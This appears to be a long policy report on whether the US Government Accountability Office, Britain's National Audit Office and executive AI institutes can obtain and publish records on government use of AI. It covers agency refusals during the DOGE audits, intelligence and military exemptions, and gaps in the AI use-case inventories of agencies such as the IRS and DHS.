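FedScoop's *Agencies largely stonewall GAO on audit of DOGE’s data practices* (2026) describes most of the objections in the six-agency audit. The charge of bias comes from an earlier audit of staff cuts at the CFPB. Consumer Finance Monitor's *GAO issues initial report addressing CFPB reorganization and downsizing efforts* (2026) covers that audit.

| Objection | Who raised it | GAO's answer |
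|---|---|---|
| A committee's ranking member cannot request an audit | NOAA | GAO has ample authority to do the work and obtain the information |
| The matter is in litigation, or the information is too sensitive | CFPB, Education and the SEC | Neither reduces GAO's right; it has routinely obtained such records before and must protect them as the agency does |
| The requests are an undue burden | CFPB | The complaint is inconsistent with the bureau's own policies on training, security agreements and background checks |
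| The audit is biased and serves "hyper-partisan" Democrats | CFPB, in the earlier audit | GAO stands by its facts and takes no position on the policy |

Other agencies besides NOAA also objected to requests from Democrats. The summary in DiMolfetta's *Agencies withheld records needed to verify DOGE data safeguards, GAO says* (2026) counts two agencies that challenged GAO's authority in the six-agency audit. Agencies in other DOGE audits also told GAO that they did not have to answer because the requests had not come from Republican committee chairs, according to Washington Post reporting in the Daily Herald's *Agencies won’t hand over records for an investigation*.

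Their argument has some basis in section 717, which obliges GAO to act on a committee's request but not on a ranking member's. But the Comptroller General can also start an evaluation without any request, and section 716 covers whatever records GAO needs for its duties, no matter who suggested the topic. A ranking member therefore cannot force GAO to begin an audit, but once GAO begins one, the audited agency has to cooperate.

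Other parts of the same administration acted as if this were true. Four Democrats, two of them ranking members, requested the personnel audit, and nine agencies supplied documents, including the Departments of Justice and Defense. The labour board also gave GAO its logs, although Bobby Scott, the ranking member of the House education and workforce committee, was among those who had asked GAO to look into DOGE there.

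NOAA's objection is probably wrong, but it could still do a lot of damage because, when one party controls Congress and the White House, the minority is the most likely source of requests to examine the president's use of AI. The Comptroller General could address this by formally opening such audits on GAO's own initiative and saying so in the first letter to the agency. This would cost nothing, but the Comptroller General would have to be willing. Congress could settle the question by adding ranking members to section 717, or avoid it by creating a yearly reporting requirement.

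Litigation is a more common excuse for withholding records, and potentially a broader one. The CFPB refused to meet GAO's auditors or answer their questions despite at least five requests between May and September 2025, according to American Banker's *CFPB blocks GAO investigators in layoff report*. It told GAO that lawsuits over the cuts prevented it from complying. The Department of Health and Human Services gave GAO many of the documents it requested about DOGE, but refused to provide screenshots or a walk-through of its systems. The Daily Herald reports that the department was worried about discrepancies between what it gave GAO and what it produced in court. A department spokeswoman said it had been responsive and provided extensive information.

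Congress did not write a litigation exception into section 716. An agency may reasonably worry that its opponents will exploit inconsistent records, but people sue over the government's most contested programmes, so such an exception would put the AI systems that most need an audit out of GAO's reach. If disclosing internal legal advice would do serious harm, the president or the OMB director can certify this and explain it to Congress. An agency that simply cites a lawsuit gets much the same result without this certification.

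### How common are refusals?

The DOGE audits were probably close to a worst case. GAO spokeswoman Sarah Kaczmarek said in NOTUS's *Congress’ Watchdog Is Still Struggling to Get Answers on DOGE* that the "vast majority" of agencies still cooperate. GAO general counsel Edda Emmanuelli Perez said much the same in NOTUS's *The Trump Administration Keeps Ghosting Its Congressional Watchdog* (2026), but said that GAO doesn't track how many of its audits run into access problems. At a meeting with GAO staff, she had also reported "some outright denials", and officials had named OMB, the Commerce Department and three other agencies as particularly uncooperative.

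Resistance to GAO began before this administration. GAO complained in 2024 that the Department of Education under President Biden regularly delayed giving it information, and members of Congress had to intervene. When GAO studied the effects of a senator's block on military promotions, none of the 12 generals, admirals and civilian defence leaders it approached would talk to its auditors. Open refusals are new since 2025, and some were for records that GAO had previously obtained without trouble.

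GAO's leaders have advised staff to consider narrowing their requests, track missed deadlines and, if necessary, ask supervisors or members of Congress to pressure the agency. Congressional pressure worked in the Biden-era case, but it is less likely to work when the majority in Congress does not want to embarrass the president.

The third premise, that legislative bodies can see what matters, therefore looks reasonable for routine uses of AI in agencies such as the Bureau of the Fiscal Service. It is much weaker for programmes that the White House wants to protect, which are also the ones a monitor of executive power most needs to examine. GAO could discourage refusals by publishing a yearly list of the AI systems it asked about and the agencies that would not answer. Legislators can do more when they know which agency refused and which log is missing than when they hear a general complaint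 about cooperation.

### Records held by AI suppliers

An agency that cooperates fully can still hand over only the records it has. When it uses a commercial model over the internet, the supplier may hold the logs, the record of which model version produced an answer, and the safety test results.

Section 716(c) lets GAO subpoena a company's records, and a federal court can enforce the subpoena. But the subpoena power covers only records that GAO already has a right to see "by law or by agreement". For most suppliers, that right comes from the contract. Federal procurement law requires most negotiated contracts above a set value to let GAO examine records that directly pertain to the contract and interview the contractor's current employees about the transactions. The rules are in section 4706 of title 41 for civilian agencies and section 3841 of title 10 for the armed forces.

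The word "directly" narrows this right. In *Bowsher v. Merck* (1983), GAO wanted a drug company's cost records for medicines it had sold to the government at fixed prices. The Supreme Court allowed access to records of direct costs, such as manufacturing, but not to records of research, marketing and other costs that the company had not allocated to the contracts. If courts treated AI the same way, GAO could probably see logs of how a tax agency used a model, but probably not the training data or the tests that the developer ran for all its customers. Evidence that a model had been trained to have a secret loyalty would most likely be in the records that GAO could not demand.

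In 2025 OpenAI and Anthropic offered their products to federal agencies for a dollar. Depending on the contract an agency uses, a purchase at that price might fall below the value at which GAO's access becomes mandatory, even if thousands of officials rely on the software.

"Other transaction" agreements raise a further problem. These are deals outside most ordinary procurement rules, which Congress allows so that the government can work with companies that avoid conventional contracts. The Department of Defense used one in June 2025 for prototype AI work with OpenAI, worth up to $200 million. Under section 4022 of title 10, such a prototype agreement must let GAO examine the parties' records if it provides for payments of more than $5 million. There are several ways out:

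- The requirement does not apply to a company that has had no other agreement allowing a government audit in the previous year.
- If a company's only government agreements in that year were of this flexible kind, GAO may see only the types of record that those agreements opened to audit.
- A senior contracting official can waive the requirement in the public interest after notifying Congress and GAO.
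- GAO cannot examine records more than three years after the final payment.

The first of these exempts the newcomers that the agreements are meant to attract, which could include an AI company with no previous government work. Agencies could solve most of these problems in their purchase contracts. Section 716(c) also covers access "by agreement", so if a contract required the supplier to keep usage logs and show them to GAO, GAO could use a subpoena to enforce that access.

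### The National Audit Office's access

In Britain, section 8 of the National Audit Act 1983 gives the Comptroller and Auditor General access, at all reasonable times, to the documents he reasonably requires to examine how well a department has used its resources. He can also require information and explanations from anyone who holds or is accountable for those documents. This helps an AI audit in a way that section 716 does not, because the person who can explain why a department changed a system's instructions has a legal duty to do so.

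The 1983 Act gives no minister a power of certification like the US president's and sets out no timetable leading to court. In practice, a department that withheld documents would have to explain why to the Public Accounts Committee, where its most senior official answers in person for its spending. Because the chair is an opposition MP, a government cannot easily stop the committee from questioning the department. The NAO also chooses its own subjects, so a department cannot object that the wrong party requested the audit.

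For these examinations, the right covers only documents in the custody or under the control of the body the NAO is examining. A 2003 order extended access to records held by contractors, but only for audits of departments' accounts. When the NAO studies how well a department uses AI, its access to the supplier's logs may therefore depend on whether the contract gives the department control of them. The British right also appears to have had no recent public test as hard as the DOGE audits, so its advantage over GAO's right is still largely unproven in practice.

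### What executive institutes can see

Developers probably give CAISI and the AI Security Institute more access to unreleased models than GAO could demand through a contract. But this access rests largely on voluntary agreements, so a developer can decline to sign one or hold back a model. It also concerns the models themselves, and no statute gives either institute a general right to the logs, case files or instructions of a tax office or immigration service that uses those models.

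The head of government could fill that gap with an order, and DOGE shows how fast this can work. The executive order that created DOGE on 20 January 2025 told agency heads to give it full and prompt access to all unclassified records, software and IT systems. By 31 January, GAO found, a DOGE employee had access to two of the Treasury's main payment systems. GAO, relying on a law that dates back to 1921, did not report on what that employee could see until April 2026. Even then, it could not say what a colleague of that employee had seen by looking over people's shoulders.

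An executive institute with such an order could collect evidence on government AI much faster than GAO. But the president could exempt particular agencies from the order, or withdraw it once the institute started asking about his own decisions. CAISI would also face reluctance within its own department. The Commerce Department, its parent, was one of the ten agencies that had not given GAO the personnel information it wanted by July 2026, and NOAA, also part of Commerce, denied that a ranking member could request an audit.

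## Secret intelligence and military uses

An AI system that selects surveillance targets or recommends air strikes could give the people who control it enormous power, and few outsiders would know about it. An auditor may have no legal right to the system's records, or a right that no court will enforce. Even an auditor who sees everything may be unable to publish the findings. Auditors face all three obstacles at US intelligence agencies. The Pentagon gives GAO much better access, but GAO has not used that access to examine how commanders use AI.

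### A right without a remedy

Section 716, the law on GAO's access to records, contains no general exemption for intelligence agencies. But GAO has no right to the CIA's records of certain confidential spending, which the agency's director accounts for simply by certifying it.

GAO has a right to other intelligence records but often cannot enforce it. The U.S. Code bars GAO from suing for foreign intelligence and counterintelligence records and from subpoenaing companies for them. If the CIA and its AI supplier both refused to hand over usage logs, GAO could not take either to court. An executive order defines foreign intelligence and counterintelligence, and a president can amend it without Congress.

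GAO audited some of the CIA's spending after Congress created the agency in 1947. In 1959 it also began reviewing how well CIA programmes worked, under restrictions that the CIA imposed. In 1961 the Comptroller General decided that these restrictions made proper reviews impossible, and GAO withdrew the next year. Hinton (2001), in *Observations on GAO Access to Information on CIA Programs and Activities*, told Congress that GAO had not actively audited the CIA since. Henry Hinton, who managed GAO's defence work, described several refusals:

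- GAO asked how many classified computer systems the CIA had and what kind they were. The CIA replied that this was a matter for the bodies in Congress that oversee intelligence.
- The CIA would not meet GAO to discuss how it estimated missile threats. Officials at three departments said the CIA had asked them not to cooperate either.
- In a review of equal opportunity and staff discipline, the CIA let GAO read its personnel rules but not individual files. The National Security Agency (NSA) and the Defense Intelligence Agency opened theirs.

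A request for a list of the CIA's AI systems would closely resemble the request about computers. According to Hinton, the CIA refused when it thought a request implied oversight of its own activities. Secrecy alone does not explain the refusals, because many GAO staff had the necessary clearances and the CIA readily briefed them on subjects such as drug trafficking.

GAO also stopped pressing for access, partly because Congress rarely asked it to examine the CIA. In 2006 a GAO official said that one of the two congressional intelligence committees would have to sponsor such work (Aftergood 2006). The Comptroller General can legally start a review without a request from Congress, but needs political support to get records from an agency that GAO cannot sue.

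### The 1988 Justice Department opinion

The Justice Department has gone further and denied that GAO has any right to intelligence information. In 1988 GAO was studying whether officials who made foreign policy gave enough weight to evidence of crimes by foreign leaders. Its first case was Manuel Noriega, Panama's military ruler, and it wanted intelligence files, law enforcement files and records of internal deliberations. The National Security Council, which coordinates the president's foreign and security policy, asked whether it had to cooperate. In the Justice Department's *Investigative Authority of the General Accounting Office* (1988), government lawyers gave two reasons why it did not:

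1. GAO may evaluate programmes and activities that the government carries out "under existing law". The lawyers took this to mean statutes, and argued that GAO was asking about foreign policy that the president makes under the Constitution.
2. A 1980 law requires the executive to keep the two intelligence committees informed. The lawyers concluded that Congress had made these committees its only route to confidential intelligence.

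The argument about the committees is weak. The lawyers relied mainly on a Senate report and on remarks by senators and President Carter. These show that Congress wanted fewer committees to receive intelligence reports, but not that it wanted to stop GAO from inspecting records, perhaps on behalf of those same committees. Six months earlier, Congress had given GAO the power to sue for records, with an exception for foreign intelligence. It would hardly have needed that exception if GAO had no right to intelligence records.

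The argument about the president's constitutional powers could cause more trouble for an AI monitor. A president might rely on his own constitutional authority to order an AI-assisted strike and then deny that GAO could evaluate it. GAO's best response would be to tie its request to the statute that funds the AI system. Justice Department lawyers conceded that a request about a specific statutory programme would be a closer case.

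GAO has never accepted the opinion. Gene Dodaro, then acting Comptroller General, wrote to the intelligence committees in March 2010 that he did not agree that Congress had "implicitly exempted" intelligence from GAO's audits, according to the Federation of American Scientists. He also complained that GAO met resistance even on matters well outside traditional intelligence work. The Federation's *GAO Access to Intel Obstructed by 1988 OLC Opinion* describes how the FBI was by then citing the opinion to block a review of its counterterrorism programme, including staff vacancies. A court might well side with GAO, but GAO has no easy way to bring the question to court.

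### The 2010 compromise and Directive 114

In 2010, both the House and Senate versions of an intelligence bill included a section confirming GAO's authority. The White House threatened a veto. Members including Senators Daniel Akaka and Bernie Sanders defended the section in a letter to President Obama (U.S. Congress, 2010), noting that GAO would conduct its most sensitive audits under close control at on-site facilities.

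Congress settled for telling the Director of National Intelligence (DNI), who oversees the country's intelligence agencies, to issue a directive on GAO's access after consulting the Comptroller General. Dianne Feinstein, who chaired the Senate Intelligence Committee, presented this to the Senate as a compromise (Feinstein 2010, *Intelligence Authorization Act*). She also put into the record a letter from the DNI's general counsel, Robert Litt. Litt thought that the compromise did not change the law on GAO's access and that the directive had to conform to relevant Justice Department opinions. The 1988 opinion therefore remained in effect. The U.S. Code (*Information access by the Comptroller General of the United States*) also lets the DNI amend the directive at any time after consulting the Comptroller General.

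The DNI's office, ODNI, issued the result as Intelligence Community Directive 114. Under ODNI's *Comptroller General Access to Intelligence Community Information* (2011), the rules are roughly these:

- Agencies should cooperate with GAO as fully as possible. They may not refuse it access categorically, or withhold information only because the national intelligence budget paid for a programme.
- They should generally share finished intelligence reports that are relevant to GAO's work and information about running government-wide programmes.
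- They should generally withhold information within the intelligence committees' purview if GAO wants it for a review of "core" intelligence. This includes collection, analysis, analytical techniques, counterintelligence and funding.
- They must withhold information about intelligence sources and methods, and about covert action.
- The head of each agency is responsible for these decisions, and the agency must justify a refusal to GAO in writing.

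Most AI uses that could concentrate power would probably fall under one of these exclusions. Software that chooses whose messages to intercept is part of collection, and software that searches the messages is an analytical technique. Even the cost of such software could count as intelligence funding. GAO would have a better chance of examining AI that screens people for security clearances, because the clearance process covers the whole government. Examining this AI would still be useful, since a president could misuse it to remove officials he distrusted.

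Dodaro saw a risk in the word "core" before the directive took effect. According to the Federation of American Scientists' *Intelligence Agencies Are Told to Cooperate with GAO*, he warned that agencies had previously refused access by defining intelligence very broadly. He still welcomed the directive overall because it established a presumption of cooperation.

Under its own rules for applying the directive, the CIA withholds some material from GAO even when GAO requests it for an intelligence committee. McClanahan (2022), in *Testimony Before the House of Representatives Legislative Branch Appropriations Subcommittee*, quoted a CIA regulation under which the agency sends the restricted material directly to the committee and leaves it out of its answer to GAO. As a result, GAO's auditors cannot check the documents for the committee.

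Kel McClanahan, a national security lawyer, asked Congress to pass the section on GAO's authority that it had dropped in 2010. He repeated the request in another *Testimony Before the House of Representatives Legislative Branch Appropriations Subcommittee* (2024), and noted that GAO had more people with top-level intelligence clearances than the two intelligence committees had staff. His proposal would settle whether GAO has a right to intelligence information, but GAO could not sue for foreign intelligence records unless Congress also changed section 716(d).

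GAO can examine much of how intelligence agencies are managed, but very little of how they might use AI against people. McClanahan therefore overstates the restriction when he claims that the directive leaves GAO "basically nothing" to investigate. GAO's *Director of National Intelligence* (September 2026) counts 139 recommendations to the DNI since July 2011, of which ODNI had implemented 76. The recommendations concern the management of the intelligence agencies, their facilities and workforce, and personnel vetting. ExecutiveGov's *GAO Urges ODNI Action on Personnel Vetting, Intelligence Challenges* (2026) reports that, in one recent review, GAO found that more than 60 percent of selected data ODNI used to oversee security clearances was not reliable enough.

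### What Congress proposed in 2026

ODNI's *Intelligence Community Directives* still listed Directive 114 in spring 2026, with a notice that intelligence policies were under review for compliance with "Executive direction". The review could improve or worsen GAO's access.

Congress's latest proposals on intelligence AI rely on the intelligence committees instead of GAO. The bill described in the Senate Intelligence Committee's *Report to Accompany S. 4615, Intelligence Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* (2026) would require the DNI to:

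- review how intelligence agencies use AI in choosing and attacking lethal targets, and report to the committees;
- tell the committees about any novel use of AI before an agency deploys it;
- require labels on AI outputs that help to develop or inform lethal targeting;
- issue guidance on agentic AI, meaning systems that can carry out tasks with some independence.

Advance notice would be valuable, because an audit usually comes after a system is in use. But the DNI would report on agencies the DNI oversees, and the committees would have to check the reports with their own small staffs.

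The congressional intelligence committees already have trouble tracking intelligence spending. House lawmakers complain in their version of the intelligence bill that a "significant" amount of intelligence funding does not appear in the budget documents Congress receives, according to Federal News Network's *AI, audits and OSINT featured in House intel bill* (2026). Intelligence agencies have had to produce audited financial statements since 2014, but only one has ever received a clean audit. If an agency cannot fully account for its spending, the committees have little reason to assume that its list of AI systems is complete.

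### GAO's audits of military AI

GAO regularly audits the Pentagon, including some of its classified work. Feinstein told the Senate in 2010 that a Pentagon directive had settled earlier disputes over special access programmes, which are more tightly restricted than other classified work. A separate Pentagon instruction lets GAO see defence intelligence. The Federation of American Scientists counted 73 GAO analysts with clearances for especially sensitive intelligence in 2008.

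Access can depend on which budget pays for a system. Under Directive 114, a department's own policy on GAO takes precedence, except for national intelligence information about programmes that the national intelligence budget funds at least partly. If two military units use similar software to find targets in satellite images, GAO might be able to examine the software that the army pays for but not the software with national intelligence funding.

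GAO's main reviews of military AI have looked at how the Pentagon plans, buys and staffs it. In 2022 GAO examined AI for weapon systems, much of it still in development, and the Pentagon's inventory of AI projects. An early version of the inventory listed 685 projects but left out classified ones. In 2023 GAO found that the Pentagon had no department-wide guidance on buying AI and had not fully defined its AI workforce.

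A later GAO review of AI procurement also included the Pentagon. *GAO Identifies Key Challenges in Federal AI Procurement in New Report* (Collins, 2026) reports that officials had too few technical experts to evaluate suppliers' proposals and found AI costs hard to understand. GAO urged agencies to collect and share what they learned from each purchase.

These audits could save money and prevent bad purchases, but they did not measure how much authority commanders give to AI. A monitor would need to know how many strikes began with a software recommendation, how long an officer had to review each one, and how often officers rejected them. It would also need to know who could change the system's instructions during an operation.

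GAO may examine these questions more closely in the future. FedScoop's *GAO to monitor government AI use, hire AI experts in coming years* describes GAO's strategic plan for 2027 to 2032, which covers autonomous systems and the integrity of AI-enabled decisions in national security. But GAO released the plan under an acting Comptroller General, and a permanent one could have other priorities.

### Findings that GAO cannot publish

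If GAO obtained figures on AI-recommended strikes, it might not be able to publish them. Section 716 requires GAO to keep a record as confidential as the agency that supplied it must, and GAO staff face the same penalties as agency staff for leaking it. When a subject is classified, GAO can give Congress a classified report and publish a version without the secret material. The audited department usually decides what is secret, so it has some control over what voters learn.

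A classified report is still useful because members of the armed services committees could draw on it to question commanders in private or restrict a programme's funding. But voters and most outside experts could not check whether the committees had acted on it, and a majority that wanted to protect the president could ignore the report with little political risk.

Publishing totals might help. In 2014 the DNI began releasing yearly figures on some kinds of surveillance, including the number of foreign targets, without identifying them. Congress could require a similar figure for strikes that began with an AI recommendation, and the share of those strikes that an officer reviewed individually. The Pentagon could reasonably object that even totals would help an enemy estimate what U.S. systems can do. Delaying publication by a year or two would reduce that risk but also make the figures less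 useful as a warning.

### Secret AI in the United Kingdom

The NAO audits the accounts of Britain's three main intelligence agencies: MI5, which works mainly on domestic threats; MI6, which gathers intelligence abroad; and GCHQ, which intercepts communications. The government publishes a single financial statement for all three but keeps their full accounts secret, though the chair of the Public Accounts Committee can see them in confidence. The auditors therefore see much more than they can publish. They have occasionally published reports on individual projects, including one in 2000 on the MI5 and MI6 headquarters and one in 2003 on GCHQ's new building.

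A financial audit can establish whether an agency spent its money as Parliament intended, but it does not normally examine how intelligence officers use software. Two other bodies come closer to examining this.

| Body | What it examines | Main limits | Who reads the results |
|---|---|---|---|
| NAO | The agencies' accounts and some individual projects | Accounts show what an agency spent, not how officers use a system | The chair of the Public Accounts Committee sees the full accounts, and the public sees a combined statement |
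| Intelligence and Security Committee | The agencies' policies, spending, administration and some operations | It generally cannot examine current operations, and ministers can withhold some information | The prime minister, then Parliament and the public, without material that the prime minister considers harmful to the agencies' work |
| Investigatory Powers Commissioner | Surveillance powers such as interception, hacking and the use of bulk data | It covers the powers listed in law, not every use of AI | The prime minister, then Parliament and the public, without material that the prime minister withholds on grounds such as national security |

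The Intelligence and Security Committee consists of MPs and members of the Lords. Parliament appoints them, but only from the prime minister's nominees. The committee can question the heads of the intelligence agencies about their AI policies, which the NAO would struggle to examine by auditing the agencies' accounts.

The Investigatory Powers Commissioner is a current or former senior judge. Other judges in the office must approve most surveillance warrants before they take effect, and its inspectors later examine how agencies used their powers. The agencies must by law give the inspectors the information and help they need. Inspectors could therefore ask how software searches a large set of personal data and whether an officer reviews the results, but they could not examine the same software's use in a military targeting unit. The NAO can audit the Ministry of Defence, but it would face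 the same problem as GAO in publishing secret findings.

The prime minister's role in publication can cause long delays. The Intelligence and Security Committee sent Boris Johnson its report on Russian interference in October 2019, but the public did not see it until July 2020. Johnson did not clear it before the December election, and Parliament then took months to form a new committee. A report on a prime minister's own use of AI could be similarly delayed when voters most needed to read it.

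### Would an executive institute see more?

Supporters of executive institutes can argue that cleared staff inside the government would avoid most of these obstacles. CAISI's agreements with developers already allow tests in classified settings. The Senate bill would give the NSA's AI Security Center new duties. According to the Senate Intelligence Committee, the center would share threat information with developers and offer researchers a facility for AI security work, including testing models before deployment.

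CAISI's staff probably see more of the models than GAO does. But a test of how accurately a model identifies vehicles does not show whether an officer checks its answers before a strike. CAISI would need operational logs and orders to find that out, and monitoring government use is outside its remit.

Clearances would not guarantee access, because an agency can still decide that a cleared person does not need a particular record. The CIA refused GAO staff who had the right clearances, and unless the president ordered it to cooperate, it might also refuse CAISI staff who asked about its conduct.

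An institute that obtained the records might still be unable to tell the legislature what it found. CAISI has no general duty to report to Congress on government AI, and OMB normally reviews executive agencies' testimony before they give it. Staff at the AI Security Institute are civil servants, who give evidence to parliamentary committees on behalf of ministers. If either institute found that officers had stopped reviewing AI-recommended strikes, the government that had allowed this could largely decide what legislators heard about it.

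Inspectors general, who already report to Congress on agencies, are better suited to monitoring secret uses of AI than a model-testing institute. The House bill would give the inspector general for the intelligence agencies the same law enforcement powers that inspectors general in cabinet departments have. The current inspector general, Christopher Fox, supports the change and argued that such powers could have exposed past intelligence abuses sooner and preserved the evidence, according to Federal News Network. The powers would help him investigate officials who misuse AI, but would not stop the president from dismissing him.

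## What audits of government AI have found and missed

Civilian agencies are easier to audit than intelligence agencies, partly because they have to publish AI use case inventories. GAO, which has built much of its work on civilian AI around these inventories, has found missing systems, blank fields and one agency that published no inventory for years. It has learned much less about how far officials rely on AI in individual decisions, which matters more to a monitor of executive power.

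### How an agency makes its inventory

President Trump introduced the inventories by executive order in December 2020, and Congress wrote them into law two years later in the Advancing American AI Act. The current rules, which GAO summarises, come from an April 2025 OMB memo. An agency must list its current and planned uses of AI at least once a year, send the list to OMB and post a public version.

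Each entry covers one "use case". The Internal Revenue Service (IRS), the US tax service, defines this as applying AI to a particular business need, so one entry can include several models and datasets. At the Department of Homeland Security (DHS), each component has a manager who consults people familiar with the systems and decides what to list. A department-wide official then checks that the entries are complete and accurate.

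The agency states what the system is for, what benefit it expects, what the system produces, and whether it is in development, in use or retired. It must also decide whether the use is high-impact, meaning that the output is a principal basis for decisions that significantly affect people's rights or safety. If so, the agency has to describe its safeguards. The requirements listed in FedScoop's *Homeland Security’s updated AI inventory raises more questions than it answers* include:

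- testing and an impact assessment before deployment;
- monitoring for harmful effects;
- training for the staff who use the system;
- a fail-safe to limit the damage if something goes wrong;
- a way for affected people to appeal, and for users to give feedback.

OMB told agencies to meet these requirements by 3 April 2026 or stop using the system. An agency's chief AI officer can waive a requirement, but must justify the waiver in writing and report it to OMB within 30 days. The agency must also publish a summary.

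Many AI uses never appear in the public inventories. OMB's *Guidance on 2025 Agency Artificial Intelligence Reporting* (2026) exempts AI in national security systems, all AI within the intelligence agencies, and basic or applied research. Agencies can also leave out uses they consider sensitive and some common commercial products. They list a retired use in one more inventory and can then drop it. The Department of Defense is exempt from public reporting; its officials told GAO that it had 378 AI uses in February 2026.

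### What 3,600 uses amount to

Agencies reported about 3,600 AI uses for 2025, nearly 70 percent more than a year earlier, according to FedScoop's *Disclosed government AI use increased by 70% in 2025, per OMB*. Some of that growth came from changes in reporting. NASA's total rose from 18 to 425, mostly because it began to include research and development projects, and a spokeswoman said its actual use had not changed much. Without NASA, the increase was about 50 percent, based on the 2024 total of roughly 2,133 in Executive Gov's *Federal AI Use Cases Surge Past 3,600 as Agencies Scale Adoption*.

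The total is also a poor measure of power. A chatbot that summarises meetings counts as one use, and so does software that helps officers find people to deport. An agency could extend a system from ten officers to ten thousand without adding an entry. Of the listed systems for which agencies gave a stage of development, nearly 60 percent were still pilots or not yet deployed, according to Brookings' *Assessing the state of AI adoption across the federal government* (2026).

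The high-impact entries are more informative. Agencies listed 445 for 2025, about 12 percent of the total. In 2024 they listed 351, about 16 percent, under the Biden administration's categories of "rights-impacting" and "safety-impacting" AI. Brookings matched more than 1,000 uses across the two years and found that, of those flagged in 2024, agencies had kept an equivalent label on 175 and removed it from 32, including nine law enforcement uses at the Department of Justice. For more than half of the 32, agencies justified the removal by saying that the AI was not the principal basis for a decision.

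Even when agencies accepted the high-impact label, they left out some of the required information about safeguards for more than 85 percent of the deployed uses. Some descriptions were also very thin. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported that the Department of Justice described one FBI tool's output simply as "text".

Brookings also points out that the inventories omit AI deployed through DOGE. This is a serious gap for anyone who wants to monitor presidential power.

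### GAO's audits of the inventories

In its first government-wide review, published in December 2023, GAO compared the AI inventories of 23 large civilian agencies with federal requirements and the agencies' own data. Twenty agencies reported about 1,200 uses of AI, but only about 200 of them were in operation. Five agencies supplied complete information for every use. The other 15 made errors or left out required details, such as a system's stage of development, and two had listed software that they later decided was not AI.

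The review led to 35 recommendations to 19 agencies, including one to each of those 15 agencies to correct its inventory. It mostly checked paperwork, but it gave Congress a baseline and named the agencies that had fallen short.

Two months later, GAO looked more closely at DHS's use of AI in cybersecurity. DHS had listed two such uses, but officials told the auditors that one was not AI. GAO assessed the other, a tool that helps prevent unnecessary sharing of personal information, against 11 practices from its own AI framework. DHS had fully adopted four and partly adopted five. It had not documented where the tool's data came from or assessed whether the data were reliable. By January 2025, DHS had carried out all eight of GAO's recommendations, so the audit improved both the inventory and the management of the tool.

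The most revealing audit so far is GAO's review of the IRS, which took nearly two years and was published in March 2026. Auditors analysed the IRS's AI inventories from 2022 to 2025, tested the required fields for gaps and inconsistent dates, and used documents and interviews to look for missing systems. Two House Democrats, one of them a ranking member, had requested the audit. NOAA cited a similar request as a reason not to cooperate with GAO, but the IRS handed over its internal inventory.

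The IRS's internal list of AI uses had grown from 10 in August 2022 to 126 in June 2025. The IRS had marked 65 of the 126 as sensitive or as research that it did not have to report, so the public could learn of fewer than half. More than a quarter of the entries lacked an explanation of how the AI would benefit the agency. IRS officials said the agency had also contracted for several AI tools to help build criminal cases, but it had left these off the list.

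GAO also found long delays. In November 2022 the IRS began work on software to identify users of its systems who might be insider threats, but did not list it until June 2025. Officials said some delays occurred because the reporting rules kept changing and took time to explain to staff.

These omissions matter for the concentration of power. Tools that help build criminal cases could allow a small team to investigate many more people. Software that looks for insider threats could catch an employee who steals taxpayers' data, but officials could also use it to find a whistleblower. GAO treated the omissions as a problem of information quality and recommended better checks and clearer instructions. It did not report that the IRS had misused these systems or deliberately concealed them. The IRS agreed to all eight of the report's recommendations.

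The Small Business Administration (SBA) did not publish its first AI inventory until March 2026, although the government had been developing the requirement since 2020. SBA officials told GAO that they could not determine why the agency had not published one earlier, because they lacked documentation and the responsible staff had changed. FedScoop's *SBA behind the eightball on AI use case reporting, GAO finds* adds that by 2021 the agency had deployed a machine-learning tool to prevent fraud in pandemic loan programmes. It also had an internal list of 21 AI uses in 2024.

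Loan applicants in 2022 therefore had no SBA inventory to check for the fraud tool, and the agency had stopped using the tool by the time it published one. GAO recommended written procedures and clear responsibility for future inventories, and the SBA agreed. The audit did not establish how the tool had treated applicants, so a member of Congress would need a different audit to find out.

### Homeland Security

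DHS is a harder case because it has disclosed a lot. Its inventory of AI uses grew from 67 in 2023 to 158 active ones in the next edition, according to Just Security's *A Start for AI Transparency at DHS with Room to Grow*. The January 2026 edition had more than 200. FedScoop's *ICE drives AI use case growth within Homeland Security* attributes much of the latest growth to Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE), which added 25 uses in about six months.

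In February 2026, GAO found that DHS's January AI inventory contained the required information, according to *GAO Finds Required Information in DHS AI Inventory; Oversight Questions Remain* (EconoTimes, 2026). This was an improvement on DHS's 2023 inventory, in which GAO had found gaps. But in October, *DHS's AI Inventory Reveals the Limits of Federal AI Transparency Law* (Levinson-Waldman and Stafford, 2026) argued that the public could not use the January inventory to assess the risks and effects of specific systems.

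Both findings can be true, because GAO checked whether DHS had supplied the required information, while Levinson-Waldman and Stafford considered what readers could learn from it. An inventory can contain all the required information even when the safeguards it describes are incomplete. One example is Mobile Fortify, an app that immigration officers use to compare people's faces and fingerprints with government records. In January DHS listed it as high-impact and said that officers had used it since May 2025. DHS also disclosed that ICE had not finished an impact assessment or its plans for monitoring harm, and had no adequate fail-safe or appeal process.

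By the middle of the year, DHS had changed its answer on monitoring to "Yes, sufficient monitoring protocols have been established", but it gave no results from that monitoring. ICE also said that it does not own, train, test or evaluate the matching models, which Customs and Border Protection (CBP) operates. *DHS AI Surveillance Arsenal Grows as Agency Defies Courts* (Hendrix, 2026) describes reporting by the news site 404 Media that the app had misidentified one woman twice during a raid. The inventory gives no error rate, so readers cannot tell whether that was a rare failure.

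There is still some tension between GAO's finding and the October analysis, because Levinson-Waldman and Stafford also accuse DHS and ICE of failing to meet even the Trump administration's minimal transparency standards. Timing may explain part of the disagreement. GAO reviewed the January inventory, and FedScoop found some striking changes when DHS posted an update in July:

- CBP removed the high-impact label from an identity app for travellers and erased the information it had previously given about risks. It did not explain why.
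- ICE reclassified its licence plate reader as a pilot, which can exempt a system from the minimum safeguards, and deleted its answers about those safeguards. DHS said the tool had been operational since September 2025.
- ICE disclosed that a translation tool, which officers use in immigration interviews, had been in operation since June 2025. In January it had listed the tool as not yet deployed.
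- ICE retired "Hurricane Score", which had rated from one to five how likely people were to abscond while awaiting decisions in their immigration cases. ICE had used it since 2019.

An auditor who looked only at the latest version would miss the deleted answers. GAO could save each edition and publish a yearly list of changes to labels, dates and safeguards. It could do this from public files, even if an agency refused to cooperate.

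### "Presumed high-impact but determined not high-impact"

The OMB memo presumes that certain kinds of AI are high-impact, including many law enforcement uses and biometric systems such as face recognition. Agency officials can override this presumption if they decide that a system's output is not a principal basis for decisions with significant effects. The agency then labels the system "presumed high-impact but determined not high-impact", and the minimum safeguards no longer apply.

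DHS gave this label to 46 uses in January and classified 51 as high-impact. Agencies across the government used the label 110 times. For most of the 46 uses, DHS argued that the AI only supported a decision that a person made.

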